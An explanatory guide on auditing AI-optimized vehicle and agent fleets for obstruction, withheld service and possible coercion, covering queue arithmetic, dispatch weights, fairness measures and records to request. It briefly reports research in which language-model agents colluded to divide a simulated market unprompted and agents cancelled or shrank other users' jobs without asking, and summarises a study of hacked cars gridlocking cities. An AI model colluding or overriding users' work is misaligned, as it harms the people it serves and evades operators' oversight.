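# Coercive Effects of AI-Optimized Fleets: Auditing Collective Behavior and Assigning Responsibility

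## Deciding what is being investigated: accident, side effect or coercion

An AI-optimized fleet is a large number of vehicles, couriers or software agents that take instructions from one system. Ride-hailing companies, robotaxi services and parcel carriers run such fleets, and some organisations now run teams of software agents in the same way. The operator is the company or public body that runs the fleet and sets its goals. The optimizer is the software that assigns tasks, routes, prices or access across the fleet, and the objective function is the quantity it is set to maximize or minimize.

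Because one system directs every unit, many small decisions can combine into a fleet-level effect that is not visible in any single decision, such as a street that an ambulance cannot get through or a district where cars rarely come. Some of these effects are mistakes, and some are by-products of a business that runs as intended. In principle, an operator could also produce one on purpose to put pressure on people. An investigator has to form a view early about which of these is in question, because it affects which records to request and what comparison to make.

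### From request to instruction

*Sequential Decision-making for Ride-hailing Fleet Control* (Pilot and Siddig, 2025) describes how a ride-hailing company that owns its vehicles assigns them through the day. Each request has an origin, a destination, a number of passengers, a fare, and deadlines for response and pickup. At regular intervals, the system reviews all open requests, along with each vehicle's location, empty seats, remaining range and when it will next be free. Constraints rule out pairings that cannot work, such as a car with too few seats or one that would arrive after the pickup deadline. The optimizer then picks the combination of remaining pairings with the highest expected reward, defined here as fares minus detour penalties and charging costs. Finally, the system instructs each vehicle to collect someone, relocate, recharge, wait or continue what it was doing.

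A request that loses in one round goes into the next, and the system treats it as rejected once its response deadline has passed. A customer may therefore lose to other requests over several rounds and be rejected without any person or software ever deciding to refuse that customer.

Large platforms work in a similar way. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system at the Chinese company DiDi collects orders and drivers at fixed intervals and filters the possible pairs by pickup distance, service range and other business rules. In the conventional design, statistical models then estimate how likely each driver is to accept and how likely either side is to cancel. A hand-written value function turns those estimates into a weight for each pair, and a solver finds the best overall matching. The comparison policy in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft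 II* (2026) uses the same basic method. It multiplies a match score by the driver's probability of accepting and finds the matching with the largest total in each cycle.

Liu and colleagues write the problem as

M* = arg max U(M; G), over all M in F(G)

where G is the batch of orders, drivers and possible pairs, F(G) is the set of matchings that use each order and each driver at most once, and U is the business value of the matching. They define U over the complete assignment, because pairs compete for the same drivers and orders. A driver who looks like the wrong choice for one passenger may be the right choice for the batch. GenMatch itself replaces the prediction, valuation and matching stages with a single trained model, which DiDi tested in five cities outside China. An investigator who could once have asked for the hand-written value function may find that a newer system has none.

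### What a check of single decisions misses

Suppose two drivers are free and three requests are open. Two requests come from the city centre and would add 10 and 9 to the objective function, whichever driver takes them. The third comes from an outlying district and would add 6. The optimizer assigns both drivers to the central requests, for a total of 19, and the third request waits. A minute later two more drivers are free, but two more central requests have arrived, and the result is the same. After a few rounds the outlying request expires.

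An auditor now draws a dispatch from the log. The driver was available, the route was legal, and no other assignment in that batch had a higher total score. The dispatch passes, as would every other dispatch in the log, even though the outlying district has had no service all day. A filter on service range could exclude the same district before scoring began, and the logged dispatches would still pass.

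The figures are invented, but specialists know the pattern. Pilot and Siddig cite research on customers far from central locations who are rejected excessively, but they leave fairness measures out of their own model. Their objective function is reasonable for a business, but it has no term that would capture this harm.

Physical obstruction can build up in the same way. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a Tesla driver's video of 23 driverless Waymo cars lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. If so, each car obeyed the road markings, and the obstruction came from all of them doing so at once. Empty miles also add up, but less visibly. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from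 data collected by California's regulator, that Waymo drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Some empty driving is unremarkable in any one trip, since a car has to reach its next rider.

AI safety researchers now treat collective harm as a separate category. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists multi-agent risks separately, including hazards that are absent when agents operate alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many have each contributed a little, makes accountability hard to trace in large systems of agents.

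Some of this work is experimental. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, cite a study in which language-model agents learned to divide a simulated market among themselves without being told to collude. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines agents that draw on a shared energy reserve. A withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand, but similar withdrawals by several agents can deplete the reserve and reduce later service for the group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a comparison of single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria.

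Most of these studies concern separate agents that influence one another, and a centrally run fleet differs in who can be blamed for the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. In the tier called singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. The framework was written for agents built on language models, and Reid and colleagues do not claim that it extends further, but the description fits a robotaxi company well. Agents with different owners may produce an outcome that nobody planned, but when one optimizer computes the joint assignment, somebody chose what it maximizes and can change it. The research is therefore a good reason to distrust checks on single actions, but a much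 weaker basis for an operator to claim that the result merely emerged.

### What coercion means

Coercion requires more than harm to a population. Modern discussion of the term starts from the conditions the philosopher Robert Nozick set out in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives in simplified form. One party coerces another out of an action if the first aims to prevent the action and announces a consequence that would make it less attractive, and the second believes this and holds back at least partly to avoid the consequence. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book set the standard for later work, proposed a two-part test. A demand is coercive if the person making it would respond to a refusal by leaving the other person worse off than they ought to be, and if the other person has no reasonable choice but to give in.

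Both accounts fit a robber with a gun better than a fleet. Nozick requires a threat that is communicated and succeeds, so his account would exclude an operator that blocks a neighbourhood's streets without announcing anything, or one whose threats the residents resist. The encyclopedia also describes an older and broader view, from Aquinas through Hobbes and Kant to the 1960s, that includes direct force and punishment as well as threats. In J. R. Lucas's 1966 version, a person suffers force when something stops them, despite all their efforts, from doing what they want and could otherwise have done. That comes close to describing a resident whose street is full of stationary cars. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most accounts since Nozick explain coercion by what changes for the victim, and argues for attention to the coercer's role and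 power. An investigator needs to examine the operator's role too, because a blocked street looks the same to the people in it whatever the reason for the blockage.

A working definition can follow the older view: coercion is harming people or threatening them with harm to make them, or someone who answers to them, act differently, or to punish them for not doing so. The phrase "someone who answers to them" covers cases where residents are held in traffic to put pressure on their mayor. Under this definition, pressure can be coercive even if it fails, and coercion can be lawful, as it often is when police and courts use it.

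The definition yields three questions for an investigator.

1. Was a population harmed?
2. Did someone stand to gain compliance, or to punish?
3. Did the operator know of the harm or intend it?

The first question needs a baseline, meaning what people could have expected without the conduct under investigation. Suppose an operator cuts service to a district and, some months later, proposes to restore it if the council drops a fee. Measured against last month's service, this is an offer. The philosopher David Zimmerman, discussing an employer who keeps a destitute worker from leaving an island, instead compared the proposal with what the recipient would have faced had the proposer not interfered. By that standard, the operator's proposal is a threat. Investigators should therefore avoid taking a baseline from a period that the conduct may already have affected.

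A company is usually free to leave a market that loses money, and to say during a dispute over regulation that it might. On Wertheimer's test, whether this is coercive depends largely on whether residents had a claim to the service, for instance under a licence condition or a contract. Other philosophers hold that even an offer can coerce when one side has far more power than the other. An investigator does not have to settle this disagreement, but should record what the operator owed, and to whom, separately from what the operator did.

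On the second question, ordinary profit does not count. A company that neglects a district because trips there pay badly makes money from that choice but does not gain anyone's obedience. The person who stands to gain may be someone other than the operator, such as a client or a public official. Even a clear "yes" shows only that someone had a motive.

The third question combines knowledge and intent, but an operator may know of a harm without wanting it. An operator may also learn of a harm only after it has begun, through complaints or a regulator's letter, and then choose to let it continue.

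### Three kinds of case and two forms of harm

In an accident, the operator neither intended nor foresaw the harm. For example, a driverless car might encounter a situation its designers did not plan for and stop in front of a fire engine. Such events are common enough to worry regulators. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that the US road-safety agency is pressing developers whose vehicles impede emergency services. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they have no script to handle as the company expands to 15 US cities.

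An accepted side effect is a harm that the operator knows about and tolerates because avoiding it would mean giving something up, though nobody wants to change the victims' behaviour. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026), people in Westchester complain that Waymo cars repeatedly park on their blocks at all hours and turn quiet streets into staging areas. This is a possible example, but only if the company knew and carried on. The modelling literature suggests that such an effect may start with an assumption about where idle vehicles can wait. Some fleet models let them wait anywhere, while others confine them to particular car parks. Pilot and Siddig let them wait anywhere because it simplifies the problem.

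In deliberate coercion, the operator uses harm to get what it wants. A hypothetical example is an operator that slows pickups in a district until its council withdraws a fee.

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) sorts harmful multi-agent systems into only two groups. In the first, people deliberately build the system for illicit ends, and responsibility traces fairly directly to them. In the second, deviance emerges unplanned and responsibility is diffuse. Fleets need a third category between these, the accepted side effect, because a company that monitors its fleet's aggregate figures will often know what the fleet is doing to a street well before anyone could show that the company wanted that result.

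The first classification of a case is a hypothesis to test, because the category can change or turn out to be wrong. If an operator's cars keep blocking fire engines after a public warning from the safety agency, the operator can hardly call the next incident unforeseen. A deliberate case may well look like a side effect at first, because the operator can offer a plausible technical reason as cover.

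The harm takes one of two forms, obstruction or delay. In an obstruction, or blockade, the fleet's units occupy space that other people need. This affects everyone who uses the street, including people who have never been customers, and it leaves traces that outsiders can film. In a delay, the fleet withholds or slows service to those who depend on it, whether riders, parcel recipients or drivers looking for work. There may be nothing to film, and a single late car is little evidence, so the harm shows only when someone compares one district or group with another, or with its own past. Whether people were entitled to what they lost also matters more in a delay, because people generally have a right to use a public street but may have no right to a taxi. Software agents can cause either kind of harm, by taking up every appointment in a booking system or by leaving one group's applications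 at the back of the queue.

### The state of the evidence

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case in which an operator deliberately used an AI-run fleet to coerce a population. It did find malfunctions, residents' complaints and disputes with regulators. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because a well-concealed one would look like one of these to outsiders.

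Investigators can currently learn from three related kinds of event. Accidents, such as the mass stoppages of driverless cars in Wuhan and San Francisco, show how much obstruction a fleet can cause and what records it leaves, but not how to recognise intent. Platform disputes, such as the lockouts that kept New York ride-hailing drivers from logging in, show operators restricting access to work on a large scale and defending it on business grounds. The best examples of a purpose hidden behind a pretext are older and involve no optimizer. In Fort Lee, New Jersey, officials closed lanes to punish the town and presented the closures as a traffic study. An investigator who alleges deliberate coercion by a fleet has to draw inferences from these separate kinds of event, and the operator's lawyers will challenge each inference.

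## Understanding how routine decisions add up to a blockade or a delay

An investigator who suspects that a fleet has blocked a street or deprived a district of service needs to know how ordinary decisions could have caused this. Most of the arithmetic is simple, involving traffic queues for a blockade and, for a delay, the value an optimizer assigns to different people's time. The worked examples use invented figures unless they cite a source.

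### One stopped car

A road with two lanes in one direction can carry, say, 3,600 vehicles an hour. Traffic flows freely when 3,000 arrive each hour. If a driverless car stops in one lane, capacity halves to 1,800 and the queue grows by 1,200 vehicles an hour, or 20 a minute. By the time the car moves off ten minutes later, 200 vehicles are waiting.

The road is back to full capacity, but it can carry only 600 vehicles an hour more than are still arriving, which is 10 a minute. The queue therefore takes another 20 minutes to clear. It has lasted 30 minutes in all, with an average length of 100 vehicles, so the total delay is 3,000 vehicle-minutes, or 50 vehicle-hours. (A vehicle-hour is one vehicle held up for one hour.)

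Two thirds of that delay comes after the car has gone, so a record of the stop alone misses most of the harm. The delay is also spread across about 1,500 vehicles, which lose two minutes each on average and four at most, and few drivers would bother to report that.

With these figures, a stop of T minutes causes 30T² vehicle-minutes of delay, because a longer stop produces a longer queue that also takes longer to clear. Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen, in *Stochastic Incident Duration*, also find that delay from road incidents in general is proportional to the square of the duration, as long as the queue stays on one road. One 20-minute stop therefore causes 200 vehicle-hours of delay, compared with 20 vehicle-hours for ten separate two-minute stops, although the cars stand still for the same total time.

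For this reason, Knoop and colleagues calculate that using the average duration of blockages on Dutch motorways would understate the average delay by 24%. A common US rule of thumb, which the National Academies' *Guidelines for Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Incident Management Strategies* lists with caveats, has the same weakness because it adds four minutes of travel delay for every minute that an incident blocks a freeway lane, however long the incident has already lasted. The relation also explains why a shortage of human help can be so damaging. If stopped cars wait for a remote worker's advice, a backlog of requests like the one at Waymo lengthens many stops at once.

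Halving the capacity is a conservative assumption, since drivers slow down to pass an obstacle. The Federal Highway Administration's *Guide for Highway Capacity and Operations Analysis* reproduces figures from the 2010 Highway Capacity Manual, a standard American reference for road engineers. On a freeway with one of two lanes blocked, only 35% of the capacity remains. With that figure, the ten-minute stop would cause about 94 vehicle-hours of delay instead of 50. City streets with traffic lights behave differently from freeways, so an investigator should get counts of both demand and capacity for the street in question. If only 1,500 vehicles an hour had been arriving in the original example, the open lane would have carried them all without a queue.

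The example also ignores the space the queue takes up. At about seven metres per vehicle, 200 vehicles fill two lanes for 700 metres, which would span several junctions in many city centres. Knoop and colleagues find that once a queue reaches other roads, delay grows faster than the square of the blockage's duration. The queue is then also delaying people who never meant to use the blocked road.

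### Many stopped cars

When several cars stop, the effect of each depends on where the others are. On a two-lane road, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but two side by side close the road. Suppose that in any short stretch, each lane independently has a 10% chance of being blocked by a stopped car. The chance that both are blocked is 1%, and on a street with 20 such stretches, the chance of at least one closure is about 18%. If the chance for each lane doubles to 20%, the chance of at least one closure rises to about 56%.

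Physicists study effects like this using percolation theory, which describes when scattered pieces join up to span a whole material. In 2019 Skanda Vivek, David Yanni, Peter Yunker and Jesse Silverberg applied it to Manhattan to study what would happen if hackers suddenly disabled large numbers of internet-connected cars. They simulated traffic moving around stalled cars, calculated how likely the stalled cars were to block every lane of a street, and combined the result with a model of the street network.

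Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that randomly stalling 20% of all cars at rush hour would freeze traffic, breaking the city into small islands where drivers might move a few blocks but could not cross town. Stalling 10% would slow traffic enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. The American Physical Society's summary, *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, gives a figure of about 30% rather than 20% for midday traffic. These figures are compatible because the threshold is a density of 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, which is a smaller share of the traffic when the roads are fuller.

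The model treats each road as either open or blocked, places the stalled cars at random, and does not send traffic from blocked roads onto others. Yunker told Georgia Tech that including such effects would probably lower the threshold, and that cities without a regular grid might fare worse. A later paper by Vivek, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), simulates jams that spread outward from blocked vehicles. The 2019 team did not estimate how likely an attack was.

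The study is good evidence that obstruction can rise abruptly once enough vehicles have stopped. Its percentages are little help in judging what a particular robotaxi company did, because a single fleet rarely makes up close to a fifth of a city's traffic. On one street, far fewer cars may be enough to obstruct traffic, as the line of Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street suggests.

The danger of a shared cause does carry over to fleets. Suppose each of 100 cars stops for ten minutes once in a ten-hour day. If the stops are unrelated, fewer than two cars are stopped at any moment, on average. If one fault stops them all at once, all 100 are stopped for the same ten minutes. The log shows 100 ten-minute stops in both cases, and only the start times differ.

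Citing traffic police, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go cars malfunctioned at once in Wuhan on the night of March 31, 2026. A shortage that affects many cars at once may have a similar effect. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the July 4 holiday that year.

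### How a weight becomes a delay

A single number in the objective function may cause a delay. Suppose a dispatching system has one free car, which would save 5 minutes of waiting in district A or 6 minutes in district B. The objective function values a minute in B at 0.7 of a minute in A, so the system compares 5 with 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 and sends the car to A.

Taken alone, that dispatch would pass an audit, since the alternative would have saved just one minute more.

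Now suppose the two districts compete for a car 100 times a day, and the possible saving in each is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten minutes. After a year, the totals look like this:

| | Equal weights | B weighted at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Times a day that B gets the car | 50 | 35 |
| Hours of waiting saved in A | 2,028 | 2,545 |
| Hours of waiting saved in B | 2,028 | 1,419 |
| Hours saved in both districts | 4,056 | 3,964 |

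B loses 30% of its benefit from the service, while the total for both districts falls by about 2%. The weight changes 15 of each day's 100 decisions, and each change reduces the total time saved by an average of one minute. An auditor who samples single dispatches will therefore mostly draw decisions that would have been the same with equal weights, and one who checks the citywide average will see almost no loss.

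An investigator cannot tell from the weight alone why someone chose it. The operator may have found that trips from B tend to end far from the next customer, which makes them expensive. A safety team may have wanted fewer pickups in B because cars there have to stop beside fast traffic. Or an executive may have wanted to punish B because its council had imposed a fee. The dispatch log would be identical in all three cases. An investigator can learn what the weight did by rerunning past requests through the optimizer with the weight set to 1, but needs other evidence to learn the reason for it, such as who set it, when, and based on what analysis.

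A weight that lowers a district's priority may also have no label. It can come from a penalty for long pickups or from a statistical estimate that customers there cancel more often. With a system like DiDi's GenMatch, the investigator has to infer the weight from how the system treats similar requests in different places.

An operator can exclude an area on cost alone, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) describes an optimizer that chooses which part of a road network to serve within a fixed budget of fleet time and infrastructure. The main inputs to its case study are demand, taken from New York taxi records that divide Manhattan into 63 zones, and a simplified road map of about 4,300 nodes. Streets can go unserved even though nothing in the calculation refers to who lives there or what they have done.

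### Unequal delay in an efficient system

Even an optimizer that values everyone's time equally can produce large inequalities. Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road's travel time is proportional to the number of people who use it, from 30 minutes if half of them do to 60 minutes if everyone does.

When the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one, and the trip takes each of them 60 minutes. An optimizer that sends half of them along each road cuts the average to 45 minutes. If a share x of the drivers takes the narrow road, the average time is 60(1 − x + x²) minutes, which is lowest when x is one half. But the drivers sent along the wide road still take 60 minutes, while those on the narrow road take 30.

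The economist Arthur Pigou introduced the two-road model in 1920. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) reports that Pigou meant it to support a tax on industries with diminishing returns, and that it became the starting point for analyzing traffic congestion only in the 1950s. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version equivalent to the one above and defines unfairness as the longest travel time divided by the shortest among people making the same trip. When the optimizer takes over, total travel time falls by a quarter and unfairness rises from 1 to 2.

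A two-to-one gap is therefore not evidence of bad intent, and it may not even be evidence of harm, since the drivers on the wide road take exactly as long as they did before. Whether they have lost anything depends on the baseline. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, compare three measures that give different answers here:

- The slowest time divided by the fastest is 60/30, or 2.
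- The average time divided by the fastest is 45/30, or 1.5.
- The slowest time divided by the time everyone would face without central direction is 60/60, or 1.

Opposing expert witnesses could present all of these numbers in court, and each number would correctly describe the same traffic. Statistical tests can show that waits differ by more than chance would produce, but an optimizer with no coercive purpose would often produce such differences too.

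But an operator cannot explain every inequality this way. Su and colleagues give an example with two such pairs of roads, one after the other, where each driver takes one road from each pair. Total time is again lowest when half the drivers use each road. With the figures above, the operator could send half the drivers along both wide roads, which takes 120 minutes, and the rest along both narrow roads, which takes 60. Or it could give every driver one wide road and one narrow road, so that everyone takes 90 minutes.

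The total travel time and the number of vehicles on each road are the same under the even and uneven assignments. An investigator therefore cannot tell them apart from traffic counts and needs records of individual journeys. The same reasoning applies over several days if an operator could rotate who takes the slow road. Efficiency may require somebody to take it each morning, but in this example it gives no reason to choose the same people every time.

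Reducing inequality may also add little to total travel time. Jalota and colleagues developed a method that uses one adjustable number to balance the even travel times that result when drivers choose their own routes against the lowest total travel time. On models of real road networks, they could cut unfairness by half while adding at most 2% to total travel time. An operator that says fairer service would be ruinously inefficient should be able to produce a similar calculation for its own fleet.

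The theory also limits how unequal an efficient assignment can be. Su and colleagues use a standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, in which the extra travel time on a road rises with the fourth power of its traffic. Their results imply that, under formulas of this kind, when an assignment minimizes total travel time, the slowest route in use takes at most five times as long as the fastest for the same trip. Minimizing total travel time would not explain a larger gap. These results describe steady road traffic between fixed points, so the 2% and the factor of five may not hold for taxi dispatch or parcel delivery.

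### The case for central optimization

In the two-road example, central direction saves drivers an average of 15 minutes compared with letting them choose for themselves. A toll could achieve the same split without anyone giving orders. If the charge for the narrow road were worth 30 minutes of a driver's time, the two roads would be equally attractive with half the drivers on each. But someone has to set the right toll. The economist Frank Knight argued against Pigou that a private owner of the congested road would do so. Salant and Seegert (2018), in *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited*, find that two or more private owners would set efficient tolls only in a special case.

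Recent experiments with software agents also favour central coordination. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five language models in 77 scenarios where the users shared something scarce. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or a booking.

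Teams did worse than the coordinator in all of these settings. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result from the computing budget, while a team whose agents could message one another achieved 30%. In the code queue, the figures were 92% and 81%. At the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if someone with a routine one moved. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the coordinator succeeded in 85% of cases and the team in 70%. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams.

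The teams failed in several ways. As the group sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but in a third to a half of cases the request had not reached its working context when it placed the order. Agents built on some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Episodes with this interference usually had higher group scores, so a high score does not prove that an operator treated people well.

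*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines a simpler coordination problem. Groups of nine agents divided their requests between two resources, and a group could complete all eight of its jobs only if it sent at least six requests to resource A and at least two to resource B. In one condition, every agent in a group saw the same random number, and in another each saw a different one. One model's agents sent almost the same total to A in both conditions, 160 of 216 requests with the same number and 158 with different numbers. But with different numbers, the choices varied within groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. A central dispatcher could have assigned the requests in the right proportion.

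Other remedies besides central control also worked. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's separate agents stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 team succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for its coordinator. With the shared computing budget, teams of four or eight agents beat the coordinator once they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value, but the largest teams did not. The gap at the clinic also nearly disappeared for some models when patients gave all their information in a single call.

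These experiments were simulations with language models, so they are indirect evidence about vehicles. The coordinator also had no business of its own to protect, and in most of the settings the researchers scored it on what it achieved for the users as a group. A fleet's optimizer works for an operator that may have other aims. The experiments and Pigou's example are good reasons to let one system direct many vehicles, but they do not explain why that system weights a minute in district B at 0.7 of a minute in district A.

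## Getting records that show the whole fleet

A dispatch log can show that fewer cars went to district B without showing that someone had set the district's weight in the optimizer to 0.7, or why. Investigators therefore need records of how the optimizer assigned vehicles as well as where the vehicles went. Fleet-wide evidence can come from the operator's logs, trip records that a regulator requires companies to file, tests that outsiders run with many accounts, and data that drivers or users donate. Normally only the operator's logs include the optimizer's settings, but investigators can use the other three sources to check those logs.

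### What the record should contain

To reconstruct a fleet's decisions, an auditor needs at least the following:

| Item | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| Time | When each request, decision and movement happened, to the second |
| Place | Where the vehicle, the pickup point and the destination were |
| Request | What the customer asked for, including requests that expired or that the customer gave up on |
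| Options considered | Which units could have taken the job, how they scored, and which rule excluded the rest |
| Choice made | The assignment, price, delay or refusal that followed |
| Version of the objective function | The weights, filters and prediction models in use at that moment |
| Who changed it | The person behind each change, with the date, the stated reason and any approval |

Ordinary vehicle logs record times, places and completed trips. Suppose they show the average wait in a district rising from five minutes to eight on March 3. More customers, fewer drivers, roadworks or a lower weight for that district in the optimizer could each have caused the increase, and the cars' movements might look the same in every case.

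The optimizer's settings help the auditor narrow down the causes of the extra wait. If the weight fell from 1 to 0.7 on March 3, the auditor can rerun past requests with the weight back at 1 (a replay) and see how much of the extra wait disappears. If no setting changed that week, the operator has good evidence against the charge that it retuned the optimizer to punish the district.

The history of changes records who made each change, when, and the reason they gave. That reason may be a pretext, so the history cannot prove purpose on its own, but an investigator can use it to identify whose messages and analyses to request. Vehicle logs alone can show at most that the fleet served the district badly.

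The list of options has to show which rule removed each pairing of a car with a request, since a filter can exclude an outlying district before scoring begins. Storing every pairing could be expensive. With 500 cars and 200 open requests there are 100,000 pairs, and an optimizer that runs every ten seconds would produce 864 million of them a day. The operator can instead store the inputs, about 700 short entries per round, along with the exact software version and any random numbers it used. An auditor can then regenerate the pairs for any round in dispute.

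### The operator's own logs

Internal logs allow comparisons that outsiders could hardly make. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses Uber's trip-level data, including passengers' ratings and sensor measurements of each driver's driving, to compare licensed with unlicensed drivers, partly across the border between New York City and New Jersey. Because Uber tends to send a nearby car, which driver a passenger gets is largely random, so differences in service are less likely to come from differences in passengers.

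Investigators who want records of the whole fleet depend on its operator. A company that cooperates voluntarily can choose which researchers get access, which data fields they see and what period the records cover. Even an investigator with a court order needs the company's engineers to explain what each field means. Whether by order or request, investigators should first have the company preserve its records, since routine deletion and software updates can destroy old settings while lawyers argue about access.

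Figures that the operator calculates also need checking. Sellers (2026), in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*, describes an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who obtained the trip histories of three veteran Uber drivers in Florida and Texas. Sherman compared 100 nearly identical trips by one of them, in the same vehicle on the same 60-mile road. Uber's reported insurance and operating expenses for these trips ranged from $13.75 to $50. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay explained the variation, while the time, day and type of service did not. One driver's trips on one road cannot establish how Uber allocates costs in general, but they are a good reason to request the formula behind any cost an operator offers as an explanation.

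### Records that a regulator compels

New York and Chicago require ride-hailing companies to disclose trip data for every driver, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. These records can therefore supply a baseline from before a dispute began, which a city lacks if it starts collecting data only after residents complain.

Regulators receive only the data their rules specify. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two cities' public data omit drivers' and riders' demographics and whether a driver works full-time, and contain little about how the algorithms operate. Records also often leave out cars without passengers. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) models taxi dispatch in Manhattan with trip data from July to November 2025. Because the data did not cover empty cruising, the paper assumes that empty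 taxis travel as fast as occupied ones. That may be harmless in a pricing study, but someone investigating withheld service needs to know whether empty cars were waiting nearby.

Records that an operator is compelled to hand over are also still its own account of itself. NYC Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024) concerns drivers' utilization rate, the share of their working time spent with a passenger. The comptroller, New York's chief financial officer, asked the commission that regulates the city's taxis and ride-hailing for the individual trip records behind its published rates and for its procedures for ensuring the rates were accurate. Investigators who rely on a regulator's statistics should ask for both. Confidentiality may be another obstacle, as in San Francisco's dispute with Waymo over stoppage data.

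### Tests from outside

Outsiders can measure a fleet by posing as many customers at once. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson wrote software that imitated Uber's passenger app and ran it on 43 accounts, for two weeks in midtown Manhattan and two in downtown San Francisco. Every five seconds, each account sent Uber a location and received the positions of the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier (the factor by which Uber raised fares when demand was high).

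To capture nearly all the cars, Chen and colleagues measured how far away the eighth-nearest car usually was and spaced the accounts accordingly. They tested the method on a simulation built from records of New York taxi trips, where they knew the right answer, and it detected 97% of the taxis.

Surge multipliers normally changed every five minutes and were the same for everyone in an area. From April 2015, however, some accounts briefly received a different multiplier from their neighbours. In about 90% of these episodes, only one of the 43 accounts was affected. A tester with a single account would have had no other multipliers to compare. Chen and colleagues learned the cause only after sending their logs to Uber, whose engineers traced the differences to a bug that gave random customers out-of-date multipliers.

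The method also could not show whether a driver whose car vanished from the map had accepted a passenger or gone home. It did not record customers who wanted a ride and failed to get one, which would be a serious gap in an investigation of withheld service. Cars received new identifiers each time they came online, so Chen and colleagues could not follow a driver from day to day. They also wanted to use the drivers' app, but Uber required drivers to sign an agreement not to collect data from it. Uber's terms of service prevented them from publishing their data, though they offered part of it to researchers at well-known institutions.

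A larger test, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, used 174 human volunteers to check prices in March and April 2026. On 30 routes, 15 for Uber and 15 for Lyft, volunteers opened the app at nearly the same time and took screenshots. The median gap between a route's lowest and highest groups of prices was about 50%. On one Lyft route in Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices.

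Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) objects that these were different trips, requested at different moments. A screenshot records the time only to the minute, but conditions can change within seconds, and the app holds a quoted fare for a time while the customer decides. Uber adds that in the partial data it received, more than 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median for the route.

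That figure and the 50% gap can both be correct, because the figure describes most of the undiscounted fares and the gap is the difference between the extremes, which discounts can widen. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded base fares of about $55 to $60 in the same minute, but final prices of $41.21 to $56.96. Consumer Reports acknowledges that it could not control for driver supply, routing or expected arrival times, and it does not dispute the companies' statements that they do not personalize base fares. The test is good evidence that customers saw different prices for the same route, but weak evidence of why. An investigator with legal powers could use Uber's list of possible causes as a list of data fields to request.

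Both companies also argue that dozens of people checking one route could have raised its price. Chen and colleagues had tested for this by putting all 43 accounts where they expected no surge, such as a residential neighbourhood at 4 a.m. The multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. That result is too old to settle a dispute about today's software, but a new audit could easily include the same check.

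Outside testers can also compare a fleet's prices with a second operator's. *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Uber and Lyft prices for identical trips differed by an average of $3.50, on an average fare of $24.61. The median difference was only 47 cents. Since a gap on one trip means little, testers can look for gaps that appear in only one district, which do need an explanation.

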